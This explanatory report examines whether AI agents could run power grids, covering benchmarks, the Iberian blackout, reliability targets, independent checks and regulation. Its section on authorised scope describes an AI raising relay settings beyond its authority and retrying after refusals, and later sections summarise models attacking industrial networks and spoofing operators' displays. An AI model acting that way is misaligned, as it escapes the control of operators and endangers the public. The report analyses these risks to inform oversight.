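Some of the judgement in grid work involves finding the right data and rules. In *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?*, Akinpelu, Abbas and colleagues (2026) wrote 243 tasks based on the work of energy analysts. In one, the agent had to find the fees for each stage of connecting a plant in Texas. In another, it had to work out the most a battery could cost and still earn a 13% return, given 15 years of prices and limits on how far it could charge and discharge.

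The agents could query live market databases, search regulatory documents and run Python code. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of seven models, at 62%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 57% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 56%. On 30 of the harder tasks, removing the specialised tools cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 48% to 25%.

Akinpelu and colleagues conclude that the models are better at planning an analysis than at carrying it out. Their evidence is loose, because they compare accuracy with a 1-to-5 rating of each agent's approach, and the two measures have no common unit. Still, an agent can choose a sensible method and then get a wrong answer by retrieving prices for the wrong region or period.

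These scores probably understate what the best agents can do now. The researchers set every model to low reasoning effort to save money, and newer models have appeared since. The tasks are closer to a consultant's work than a dispatcher's, but they are messier than the engineering problems on which agents score almost perfectly. The drop in accuracy suggests those near-perfect scores depend partly on someone having prepared the data.

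### What the Iberian blackout would have required

On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost power completely. A small area of south-west France also had brief disturbances, according to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*. The blackout is a useful test case because it combined several problems that benchmarks usually treat separately.

Grid operators have to keep voltage within limits as well as frequency. They control voltage largely through reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the network without delivering energy overall. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, and generators can absorb it. If the voltage climbs too high, relays disconnect generators to protect them. If those generators were absorbing reactive power, losing them raises the voltage further, and more generators disconnect.

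A 49-member panel investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. According to ENTSO-E's (2026) summary of the panel's final report, the blackout resulted from many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, differences in how voltage was regulated, and generators in Spain that rapidly cut their output or disconnected. It was the first blackout in the continental European grid to involve a cascade of generator disconnections together with rising voltage, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

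Operators can best prevent such a cascade in advance, by scheduling enough plants that can absorb reactive power and telling each plant what voltage to maintain. An AI operator would need to notice when the cheapest schedule that meets demand leaves too little control over voltage. Trashchenkov's benchmark includes adjusting reactive power to keep voltages within limits, and the leading agents managed this on small networks. The test by Mylonas and colleagues demanded more judgement about what to examine, but it used a simplified simulator that leaves out voltage.

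Oscillations followed in the minutes before the collapse, with generators in different regions swinging against each other and power surging back and forth between them. Operators can often calm an oscillation by reducing the power flow between regions or by connecting more lines. But extra lines also produce reactive power, which can make high voltage worse. An AI operator would have to recognise the oscillation in live data, predict both effects and agree on a response with neighbouring operators within minutes.

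Current agents might be fast enough. The agents Huang and colleagues tested typically took 14 to 22 seconds per task, but most of those tasks concern a grid in a steady state, when flows and voltages are not swinging. Trashchenkov includes some problems about stability after a fault, but the agent receives a clear description of each case. None of these benchmarks requires an agent to spot an oscillation in a stream of readings and weigh one danger against another.

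The readings may not be good enough either. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the investigators could not fully reconstruct the oscillations because the grid had too few phasor measurement units, instruments that take precisely timed readings at many places at once. If experts could not recover this information in months of study, an AI in the control room could not have had it at the time.

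Once generators were disconnecting within seconds of each other, only relays and other automatic equipment could respond in time. Disconnecting customers, the usual emergency measure, can raise the voltage further because it leaves the lines more lightly loaded. An AI could have helped only by finding dangerous settings in advance. The benchmarks include setting relays on small networks, but not predicting how a whole country's protective equipment would interact.

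### Restarting a dead grid

Restarting a grid after a total collapse is called a black start. Most power stations need outside electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls. Operators therefore begin with the few that can start alone, often hydroelectric plants, or bring in power from a neighbouring grid that is still working. They energise a line to the next station, start that station, and connect customers in small blocks. Working parts of the grid grow separately until operators can match their frequencies and voltages and join them.

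Each step is riskier than it would be on a normal day. Suppose a 100-megawatt hydroelectric station is running alone at 50 hertz, the European standard, with the usual droop setting of 5%. Connecting 10 megawatts of customers lowers its frequency by about 0.25 hertz once the governor has responded, and by more for a moment before that. The same 10 megawatts would barely change the frequency of the full European grid. Customers may also draw more power than they did before the blackout, because refrigerators and heaters all start at once.

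To restart a grid after a total blackout, an AI operator would have to plan a long sequence of steps, find out which equipment still worked, and change the plan when something failed to start. Plant staff and crews would report much of this information by telephone. Trashchenkov tests whether agents can restore customers after a local fault, when the rest of the grid can still supply them. None of the 2026 benchmarks tests a restart from a total blackout.

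The AI would also have to keep running during a blackout. Control centres have backup generators for this reason. A model in a distant data centre would need backup power there and communication links that kept working across the affected region. A utility could install a model on its own premises, but it might then have to use a smaller one, and smaller models made the more serious engineering errors in Trashchenkov's tests.

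According to Digital Substation, the investigators want mandatory black-start tests every three years and after significant changes to protective equipment or generators' voltage controls. Such tests can reveal a starter that no longer works or a setting that someone changed. This suggests a limit to what simulation can prove about an AI operator, since a plan that works in the simulator may depend on equipment that has failed without anyone noticing.

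### Working without supervision

A control room runs day and night, with new readings arriving every few seconds. Conventional software could filter most of them, but an AI operator would still have to remember which lines were out of service, what it had promised a neighbouring operator, and why it had ignored an alarm.

The tasks in the 2026 benchmarks are much shorter. The agents that Akinpelu and colleagues tested averaged between 4 and 13 tool calls per question and started afresh with each new question. Even so, DeepSeek V3.2 failed to finish with a useful answer on 20% of the questions and Kimi K2.5 on 17%, compared with under 1% for GPT-5.2.

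Akinpelu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek and Kimi exceeded their context windows, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-Max-Thinking has a slightly smaller window than Kimi and failed on only 3% of the questions.

Designers can store information outside the model, but the model may misuse what it retrieves. In Shamseldein's tests, a model described results from earlier in the same conversation as "historical studies", which made them sound like independent evidence. Models also answered follow-up questions with invented details instead of looking up the stored results. Over time, such mistakes could compound. If an agent wrongly recorded that a line was back in service, every later study would start from an incorrect description of the network.

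Huang and colleagues designed their agent to keep facts, methods and lessons from earlier work. A person must approve any change that would affect other users before it takes effect, and studies pause at certain points for an engineer's decision. These precautions are sensible, but they mean the system does not work unattended. The benchmarks can't measure how well its memory would work after months of use, because each task is separate.

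So we can learn little from high scores on individual studies about whether an agent could run a control room for a week, let alone for months. The next section discusses how reliable an AI operator would need to be over such periods.

### How far simulators can help

Software can check much of the work of running a grid, which is an advantage over many other jobs that AI might take on. A simulator can test a proposed action in seconds, before anyone sends a command. It can also produce practice problems. Trashchenkov's software generated 328 new cases from the 41 types of problem and confirmed that each had a valid solution.

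Developers can use automatic checks like these to train models. Rojas and colleagues describe a method in which a program scores a model's answers and training rewards the correct ones. An agent could practise black starts thousands of times, whereas a human dispatcher may never perform one outside a training simulator. With enough effort, developers might soon improve agents at tasks they now do badly, such as choosing which failures to examine.

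A check can give the wrong result if the program behind it has a bug, though. In one of Trashchenkov's fault-location problems, three agents all correctly identified the faulty section of line, but the scoring program marked them wrong because it had misplaced the fault by one position. Trashchenkov's own tests had missed this error because the reference solution used the same faulty code. An AI operator that trusted its simulator completely could approve a dangerous action, or reject a safe one, because of a similar mistake.

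Simulators also need accurate information about the grid. Williams and Mezossy-Dona argue in *Why we can't just wait for AI to solve the energy transition* that the grid is currently limited by how little operators can see inside the network and how few ways they have to intervene quickly, rather than by a lack of intelligence. Both are executives at IONATE, which would probably benefit from spending on new grid equipment, but the investigation of the Iberian blackout supports their claim that operators lack measurements. According to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026), the investigators also said that the technology for their recommendations already exists. Spain and Portugal could therefore reduce the risk of a similar blackout without a more intelligent operator.

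Human operators also struggle with unfamiliar events. They were on duty in Spain and Portugal, and the grid still collapsed. An AI could match them without handling every rare emergency. But none of the benchmarks gave the same tasks to working dispatchers, so we don't know how far agents fall short of human operators, or whether they already do better at some of the work.

A utility could test this by running an agent alongside its dispatchers. The agent would receive the same live readings and alarms and record what it would do, but it could not send commands. Engineers could then examine each case where the agent and the dispatchers disagreed and replay it on a digital twin. Within a few months, this would show whether the agent noticed false readings and kept track of a changing network. It would show much less about emergencies, because a well-run grid might not have a serious one during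 the trial.

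## How reliable would an AI operator have to be?

If an AI agent that answers 99% of engineering questions correctly made 50 operating decisions a day with the same accuracy, it would get one wrong every two days on average. Whether a utility could accept this depends on how serious the mistakes are and whether they are caught before customers lose power.

### What a power grid can tolerate

Grid operators expect equipment to fail, so they follow a rule called N-1. A network with N components in service must stay within its limits after losing any one of them. This is why the hypothetical city could not take all its power from the distant plant. After a component fails, the weakened network may not survive a second failure, so operators have to adjust it. NERC's standards allow them at most 30 minutes to do this when exceeding a limit could start a cascade of failures.

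N-1 leaves an AI operator some room for error. If it opens one breaker by mistake, the grid should survive, just as it would if the equipment had failed. Planning errors are more dangerous. If the AI's network model had the wrong limit for one of the city's lines, it might rely on the distant plant anyway, and customers would notice nothing until a storm disconnected a line. The rule works best when failures happen separately, but copies of one AI in a dozen control rooms could all make the same mistake on the same day.

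Existing grids set a high standard. According to the US Energy Information Administration, the average American customer was without power for about 11 hours in 2024, mostly because of hurricanes. Excluding such major events, the average is usually about two hours a year, so power is available 99.98% of the time. Most of those two hours come from damage to local lines rather than decisions in control rooms. Planners in North America traditionally aim to have enough power stations that supply falls short on no more than one day in ten years. An AI that caused one widespread blackout a year would be far worse than the operators it replaced, even if it made no other mistakes.

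Engineers set stricter targets for automatic equipment that protects people from dangerous machinery. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels by how often a protective function may fail dangerously, leaving people unprotected. The table gives the limits for functions that operate continuously or often.

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
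|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | About 11 to 110 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | About 110 to 1,100 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | About 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | About 11,000 to 110,000 years |

Nobody can watch a device for 11,000 years, so engineers calculate these rates from the failures of individual parts, and reduce them by duplicating parts. This works for random failures, such as a worn contact, but not for software mistakes, because every copy of the software fails in the same circumstances. The standard therefore also prescribes how engineers should specify, write and test the software.

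A human dispatcher would not meet even safety integrity level 1. In layer of protection analysis, a common method for assessing chemical plants, engineers often assume that a person will fail to respond correctly to one alarm in ten. The plants can still be safe because shutdown systems act whether or not the person does. An AI that replaced a dispatcher but left the protective relays alone would need to be about as reliable as a good dispatcher. It would need to meet a safety integrity level only if it took over the protective function.

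### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measure of how reliably AI agents complete long tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation estimates it:

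1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks. The typical time of those who succeed becomes the task's length. For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates or on times from its own quality checks.
2. It runs the AI agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
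3. It fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to predict the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve uses the logarithm of the length, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two.
4. It finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

A two-hour time horizon describes how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could split it into independent pieces, so a hundred routine switching orders are a hundred short tasks, even if they take days. Managing a grid through a 12-hour ice storm is closer to one long task, because each decision depends on the earlier ones.

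In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to its chart. The model's 80% time horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

### From 80% to 99.9%

Neither 50% nor 80% is close to what a control room needs. The same type of curve can give a rough idea of what Claude Mythos Preview might do more reliably, if 16 hours is treated as the exact 50% horizon. A logistic curve through the two points has a simple form when it gives the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

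odds of success = (16 hours ÷ length of task)^0.845

The odds of success on a 16-hour task are 1 to 1, or 50%. A task of 3 hours 6 minutes is 5.16 times shorter, and 5.16 to the power of 0.845 is 4, so the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, which requires a task about 230 times shorter than 16 hours.

| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
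| 99% | About 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | About 16 seconds |

If an AI operator made one four-minute decision after another and failed at 1% of them, it would make 15 decisions and 0.15 mistakes an hour. That is 15,000 times the highest rate of dangerous failures allowed at safety integrity level 1. Most of the mistakes would be harmless, but even if only one in a thousand was dangerous, the rate of dangerous mistakes would still be 15 times too high.

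These figures are only illustrative, because the curve extends far beyond the data. A small change in the known points can even move the result in the wrong direction. For example, if the model's true 50% horizon were 32 hours and its 80% horizon stayed the same, the model would be more capable, but the curve would be flatter and the estimated 99% horizon would fall from 4 minutes to about 50 seconds.

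METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be more sensitive to faulty tasks. If the scoring program wrongly rejected every answer to 1% of the tasks, even a perfect agent could not score above 99%. The published horizons seem more robust. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, most of the new values fell within the earlier margins of error.

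A model could also do better or worse in a grid control room than METR's curve suggests. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and its agents did worse on messier ones. But an AI operator could learn one grid thoroughly and follow written procedures, whereas METR's agents start each task with little context.

An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an AI operator's failures were similarly concentrated, a 99% success rate could mean that it handled almost everything perfectly but always failed in one kind of situation. Engineers could have a person handle that kind of situation if they knew what it was, but they might not find out if it was a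 rare emergency.

### Can checking close the gap?

An AI does not have to be right every time if something else catches its mistakes. Take an AI operator that carries out 50 actions a day and gets 1 in 100 wrong. A separate program tests each action before the command goes out and catches 99% of the errors. The number of uncaught errors per day is:

50 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.005

That is one every 200 days instead of one every two days. A second, equally good and independent check would extend this to one every 20,000 days, or about 55 years. By this calculation, two good checks could turn a fairly unreliable AI into a very reliable system.

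The calculation holds only if the checks are independent. Suppose one error in ten comes from a wrong line limit in a network model that the AI and the checking program both use. The program would approve all of those errors, and these alone would let one error through every 20 days. A second program that used the same network model would catch none of them. Asking another copy of the same AI to review each action is risky because both copies may miss the same errors.

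A check on an AI's output is safer if it uses different information from the AI. For example, a wrong line limit in a database doesn't affect a thermometer on the line. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) is joint guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies in seven countries. It recommends training staff to test an AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or what they can see and hear.

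A check can also block correct actions. If the program in the example blocked 2% of them, it would stop about one correct action a day and one real error every two days, so two-thirds of its warnings would be false. CISA advises owners to compare false alarms with real ones, and warns that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. A person who has to review every warning may start to dismiss them without looking.

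Human approval works best when the AI acts slowly. Fifty actions a day is about one every half hour, which leaves time to examine each one. In a serious emergency, the AI might propose several actions a minute while thousands of alarms arrive, and the reviewer could not check each action properly. CISA also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually, which would make them less able to help in an emergency, when the AI most needs checking.

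Owners can reduce the harm from errors that get through by letting the AI act alone only where someone can quickly reverse a mistake, for example by restoring a substation's previous connections. A person should approve any decision to re-energise a transformer that may be damaged, because a mistake there can't be undone.

### Proving that failures are rare

A utility would need evidence that its AI operator was as reliable as the developer claimed, and testing for rare failures takes a very long time. If a system runs for T hours without a dangerous failure, the utility can be 95% confident that the true rate of such failures is below about 3 ÷ T per hour. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the upper limit for safety integrity level 1, would take 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or 34 years in one control room. Level 4 would take at least 34,000 years.

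Running the AI alongside dispatchers in many places at once would shorten the trial. The roughly 140 US transmission control centres could collect 300,000 hours in about three months, although a trial in spring would include no winter storms. Each major update also produces a different system, so evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. This is a problem because CISA advises owners to update and revalidate their models regularly.

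Owners can gather evidence of an AI's reliability in stages. CISA recommends testing first on equipment built for the purpose, then on more realistic systems with real hardware attached, and only then in live operation. Duplicate equipment and conventional protection can also reduce how much owners have to prove about the AI itself. If a relay blocked 99% of the AI's dangerous commands, the AI could issue a hundred times as many for the same risk, provided it could not change the relay.

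### Staying within authorised scope

An AI operator can solve a problem by doing something it has no authority to do. Suppose it is told to keep a line in service, but a relay keeps disconnecting the line. The AI could raise the relay's setting. The line would stay on, and a simulator might show every flow within its limit, so a benchmark that scored only the result would count this as a success. But protection engineers choose relay settings to prevent damage during a fault, and dispatchers are not allowed to change them.

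Reliability therefore includes staying within authorised scope: using only the equipment and methods that the owner has approved, and asking a person when those aren't enough. A utility can't yet assume that a frontier model will do this. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Astra is a general-purpose model, but a utility would have at least as much reason to refuse a model with this fault.

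An agent's attempts to exceed its authority can be harder to catch than its ordinary mistakes, because an agent that is refused may look for another way to complete its task. If a check blocks 99% of forbidden actions and the agent tries 100 different ones, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody intervenes, though staff in a well-run control room should step in after the first few refusals.

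Limiting what the AI is able to do is more effective. An owner can give it credentials for only certain breakers and allow changes to relay settings only from a device at the substation. CISA also recommends logging an AI's decisions under an identity separate from those of other machines and users, so that investigators can tell what it did.

Following strict limits may be the wrong choice in an emergency. *Facility licensee requirements*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), allows a new US nuclear plant to depart from its licence conditions if it must act immediately to protect the public and has no adequate alternative within them. A suitably licensed person must approve the action first. An AI operator could work under a similar arrangement if the approver was available and had time to understand the request.

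### What the rules allow

The joint guidance from CISA and its partners says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible information. By safety, the agencies mean protecting people and property from physical harm. Many dispatch decisions concern only cost, so this warning does not cover everything an AI operator would do.

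For other uses, the agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They prefer systems that send data out of the operational network to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back in. That arrangement would suit an AI adviser but rule out most forms of autonomous control, although the guidance is voluntary.

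The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, classifies AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Developers of such systems must manage risks, keep logs, and design the AI so that a person can oversee and stop it. The Act does not ban autonomous control, and an AI that only looks for the cheapest way to dispatch power plants might not count as a safety component.

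These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that a new law postponed them to December 2027 for the infrastructure category and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

North America has no equivalent for the grid. Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the US electricity sector, and expect AI adoption to outpace new standards. NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards cover the cybersecurity of systems that monitor or control the main grid. Security consultant Tom Alrich notes in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that almost all of these standards predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it.

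One of those standards requires background checks and training for people with access to control systems. Alrich reports that some grid security specialists want to revise it so that AI agents could also qualify for access. He opposes this because nobody could be 100% certain that an agent would never invent an emergency and disconnect a line. Requiring that certainty is too strict, since no dispatcher or relay provides it and N-1 exists because components fail. His argument about repairs is stronger. When a relay trips wrongly, engineers can usually find and correct the bad setting, but a developer who corrects a language model can't be sure that the same mistake won't return in a slightly different form.

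Alrich does not object to AI as an adviser. The CIP standards apply to systems that could affect the grid within 15 minutes, and he argues that they do not cover an AI if a person decides whether to follow its advice. A dispatcher who approved every suggestion within seconds would provide little protection. NERC also requires the main control rooms to staff their real-time desks with operators it has certified. Under the present rules, a utility could let AI do much of these operators' work but would still have to keep them in the room.

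The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides and concluded in 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, although some areas might need clearer guidance. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports potential gaps in 71 of the guides, some of which assume that a person will carry out an action by hand. The NRC's working group preferred new guidance to new regulations, and acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and reviewers struggle to judge whether an application is complete. According to Nuclear Engineering International, any AI in a safety system would need full testing, including tests of how it behaves when the software malfunctions.

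The NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains that, after an executive order of September 2026, the agency is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its publications. The new term refers to the same technologies, so an NRC statement about super intelligence in a power plant may concern quite ordinary software.

Part 53, a separate set of rules for new reactors, took effect in April 2026, according to the American Action Forum (2026), a US think tank. The law firm Pillsbury says it allows smaller staffs and some remote work. With limited exceptions, only licensed people may operate a reactor's controls. The rules give automation more freedom when a plant adjusts its output to follow demand. The plant must be able to immediately refuse a request to change output if it could make operation unsafe, and under the eCFR, an automated control system may refuse it.

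## Could an AI take control without permission, and how much harm could it do?

An intruder can fail many times and still do damage. Tests of what models can do to industrial equipment are therefore a better guide to unauthorised control than the reliability standards for authorised operators.

In 2026, AI models completed an attack on a simulated industrial network, broke into a simulated office network that was well protected, and moved a robot arm in a laboratory. Blacking out a large region for days would be much harder, because the attacker would have to affect dozens or hundreds of sites and keep engineers from restoring power.

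### Attacks on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests frontier models on cyber ranges, which are isolated imitations of real networks for practising attacks and defences. One range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology but also contains ordinary IT systems. Anthropic's model failed to complete it in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model got stuck in the IT systems, so the test showed little about how well it could handle industrial equipment.

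AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Cooling Tower was easier than a real target. AISI gave the model access to the network at the start, the network was small, and no defenders were watching it. AISI also did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms.

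AISI has since built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does confidential research. It contains no industrial equipment, but intruders often reach operational technology through the office network, so the result matters for infrastructure too. AISI spent five months building it and planted no weaknesses in it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI had expected no publicly available model to solve it in 2026.

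Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it was able to finish. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The researchers gave the models an objective but no hints. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

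A setup error let both models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to shield, although they still had no login details. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC, who warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he also thought that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

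In April, Claude Mythos Preview was held up by the IT part of the Cooling Tower network. The Astra models have since done very well on a much harder IT network, so Cooling Tower would probably be easier for them than it was for Claude Mythos Preview. Neither range shows what the models could do while a competent security team was trying to remove them.

### Tests on real equipment

Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting firm and defence contractor, tested frontier models on physical equipment in an isolated laboratory modelled on a factory. The laboratory had hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robot arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports the results, which the firm published in October 2026.

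The models met all eight of the firm's objectives. They were told which parts of the network they could attack but received no engineering documents. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control network in just over 16 minutes. In another test, a model found the robot arm, took control of it and moved it. In a third test, a model took over the control room displays. It also wrote that it could send commands to the controllers while the operators' screens showed false information.

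Defences sometimes worked. Firewalls and other security tools slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, one controller at first rejected a stop command, and a setting on the equipment blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. But the models often succeeded by trying something else.

The test has several weaknesses as evidence. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that people approved every break-in and every action that could have a physical effect. It also notes that Booz Allen chose the objectives and did not name the models, and that nobody has independently repeated the work. The approvals gave the models no extra skill, but they may have filtered out mistakes. A model working alone might have damaged the robot arm or been detected. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the threat. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*, it released a product for misleading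 AI attackers alongside another of its reports on AI-driven hacking.

Academic researchers Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents could push an industrial process into a harmful state and hold it there for 30 seconds. In *PLCBench*, they connected four commercial industrial controllers to simulated processes, such as heating a liquid or filling tanks, and gave each agent a network connection to a controller. Across 240 runs with five models, the agents disturbed the process for at least five seconds in 115 and achieved the full objective in 75.

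GPT-5.5 achieved the objective in 38 of its 48 runs, about half of those 75 successes. The next-best model achieved it in 15. GPT-5.5 had three runs on each of 16 combinations of controller and process, and succeeded in all three on only nine combinations. Each run involved a single controller and no staff who could intervene.

A test by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, is mainly evidence about speed. Its researchers use imitation attacks to find weaknesses in a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* says PNNL could reconstruct an attack in three hours instead of several weeks by using the company's Claude Sonnet 4 model. This is the laboratory's own estimate, and its researchers had built some of the tools the model used. But the work dates from summer 2025, and much more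 capable models have appeared since.

In all these tests, people told the models to attack. The results show what a person could do with such a model if its safeguards failed, and what a model could do if it decided to take control itself. They provide no evidence about how likely a model is to decide that.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Attackers have already used AI against organisations that run infrastructure. In May 2026 Dragos, an industrial security company, reported that an intruder had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, against several Mexican government organisations. Without being asked to look for industrial systems, Claude identified a computer at a water utility as a possible route to the plant's controls. All of Claude's attempts to get into that computer failed, according to SecurityWeek, and the attacker went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that the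 intruder had reached any control system.

The attack's failure is reassuring about that utility's defences, but it is less reassuring that the AI suggested attacking a water supply to someone who had no interest in water supplies and perhaps no knowledge of them. Help Net Security notes that the AI reduced the time and expertise the attacker needed but did not invent a new way to break in. WaterISAC, through which US water utilities share security information, similarly says in *Claude Mythos Preview* that the model of that name changes the speed and scale of existing threats.

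An AI would not need exceptional ability to harm some plants, because they are already open to attackers with conventional tools. In the six months before the Booz Allen results came out, attackers disrupted water or wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI.

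The power grid has a better record. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported that although a senior energy official said the threat was growing, the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026. One reason may be that the most capable attackers are governments. In a study of attacks on industrial systems in the Russia-Ukraine war, the Tech for Humanity Lab (2026) found that Russian state hackers ran sustained, technically sophisticated campaigns, while pro-Russian groups outside the state were opportunistic and had limited skill. An AI that gave such groups the skills of a state team would increase the number of people able to attack a grid.

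### How much disruption a catastrophe would take

Blacking out a region is an attack on a far larger scale than moving a robot arm. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 paper by Matthew van der Merwe for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines an attack that causes $100 billion in economic damage. He estimates that this would require a blackout of around 100 million people for about a week, which is roughly 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

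The best-known of those attacks hit three Ukrainian electricity companies in December 2015. TechCentral says that it left hundreds of thousands of homes without power for six hours. A simple way to compare blackouts is to multiply the number of people affected by the number of days. If the attack affected 250,000 homes with an average of 2.5 people each:

250,000 × 2.5 × 0.25 days ≈ 160,000 person-days

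GovAI's scenario of 100 million people for 7 days comes to 700 million person-days, about 4,500 times the total for Ukraine. If the Ukrainian figure of 250,000 refers to people instead of homes, the ratio rises to about 11,000. GovAI's figure is therefore roughly right, and the uncertainty about Ukraine does not affect the argument.

GovAI also considers damage of $10 billion, which would take 70 million person-days at the same cost of about $143 per person-day. The table compares these scenarios with Ukraine and with ordinary power cuts in the United States, which averaged 11 hours per customer in 2024.

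| Event or scenario | People without power | Time | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 600,000 | 6 hours | About 160,000 |
| $10 billion attack | 10 million | 1 week | 70 million |
| All US power cuts in 2024 | 330 million | 11 hours on average | About 150 million |
| $100 billion attack | 100 million | 1 week | 700 million |

*Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) uses hurricanes to question whether the fear of cyberattack blackouts matches the risk. A $10 billion attack would be about 450 times as disruptive as the one in Ukraine, but it would cause less than half the person-days without power that Americans experience in a bad hurricane year. The comparison is limited because crews from unaffected states help after a hurricane, while a cyberattack might occupy crews everywhere at once.

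The cost per person-day would rise as a blackout went on, because food spoils, backup generators run out of fuel and water systems lose pressure. A one-day blackout of 70 million people would therefore probably cost less than $10 billion. By the same reasoning, the Iberian blackout falls below this threshold, since it left more than 50 million people without power but mostly for less than a day.

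NotPetya, a self-spreading program that destroyed data on computers around the world in 2017, caused about $10 billion of damage, according to GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. Such a program copies itself to machines that run the same software, but an attacker trying to black out a region would have to deal with many companies whose equipment differs.

### Why one weak point is not enough

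Van der Merwe examines two ways an attack might cause a $100 billion blackout. The attacker could physically damage critical equipment, or start a cascade of failures and then stop operators from restoring the grid. He finds no single technical problem in either case that an AI could solve to make the whole attack possible. The hardest part appears to be coordinating different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

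The grid's design supports this conclusion. Because of the N-1 rule, an AI that controlled a single substation should not be able to black out a region. The grid is also very large. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* reports more than 7,300 power plants and 600,000 miles of high-voltage lines in the United States.

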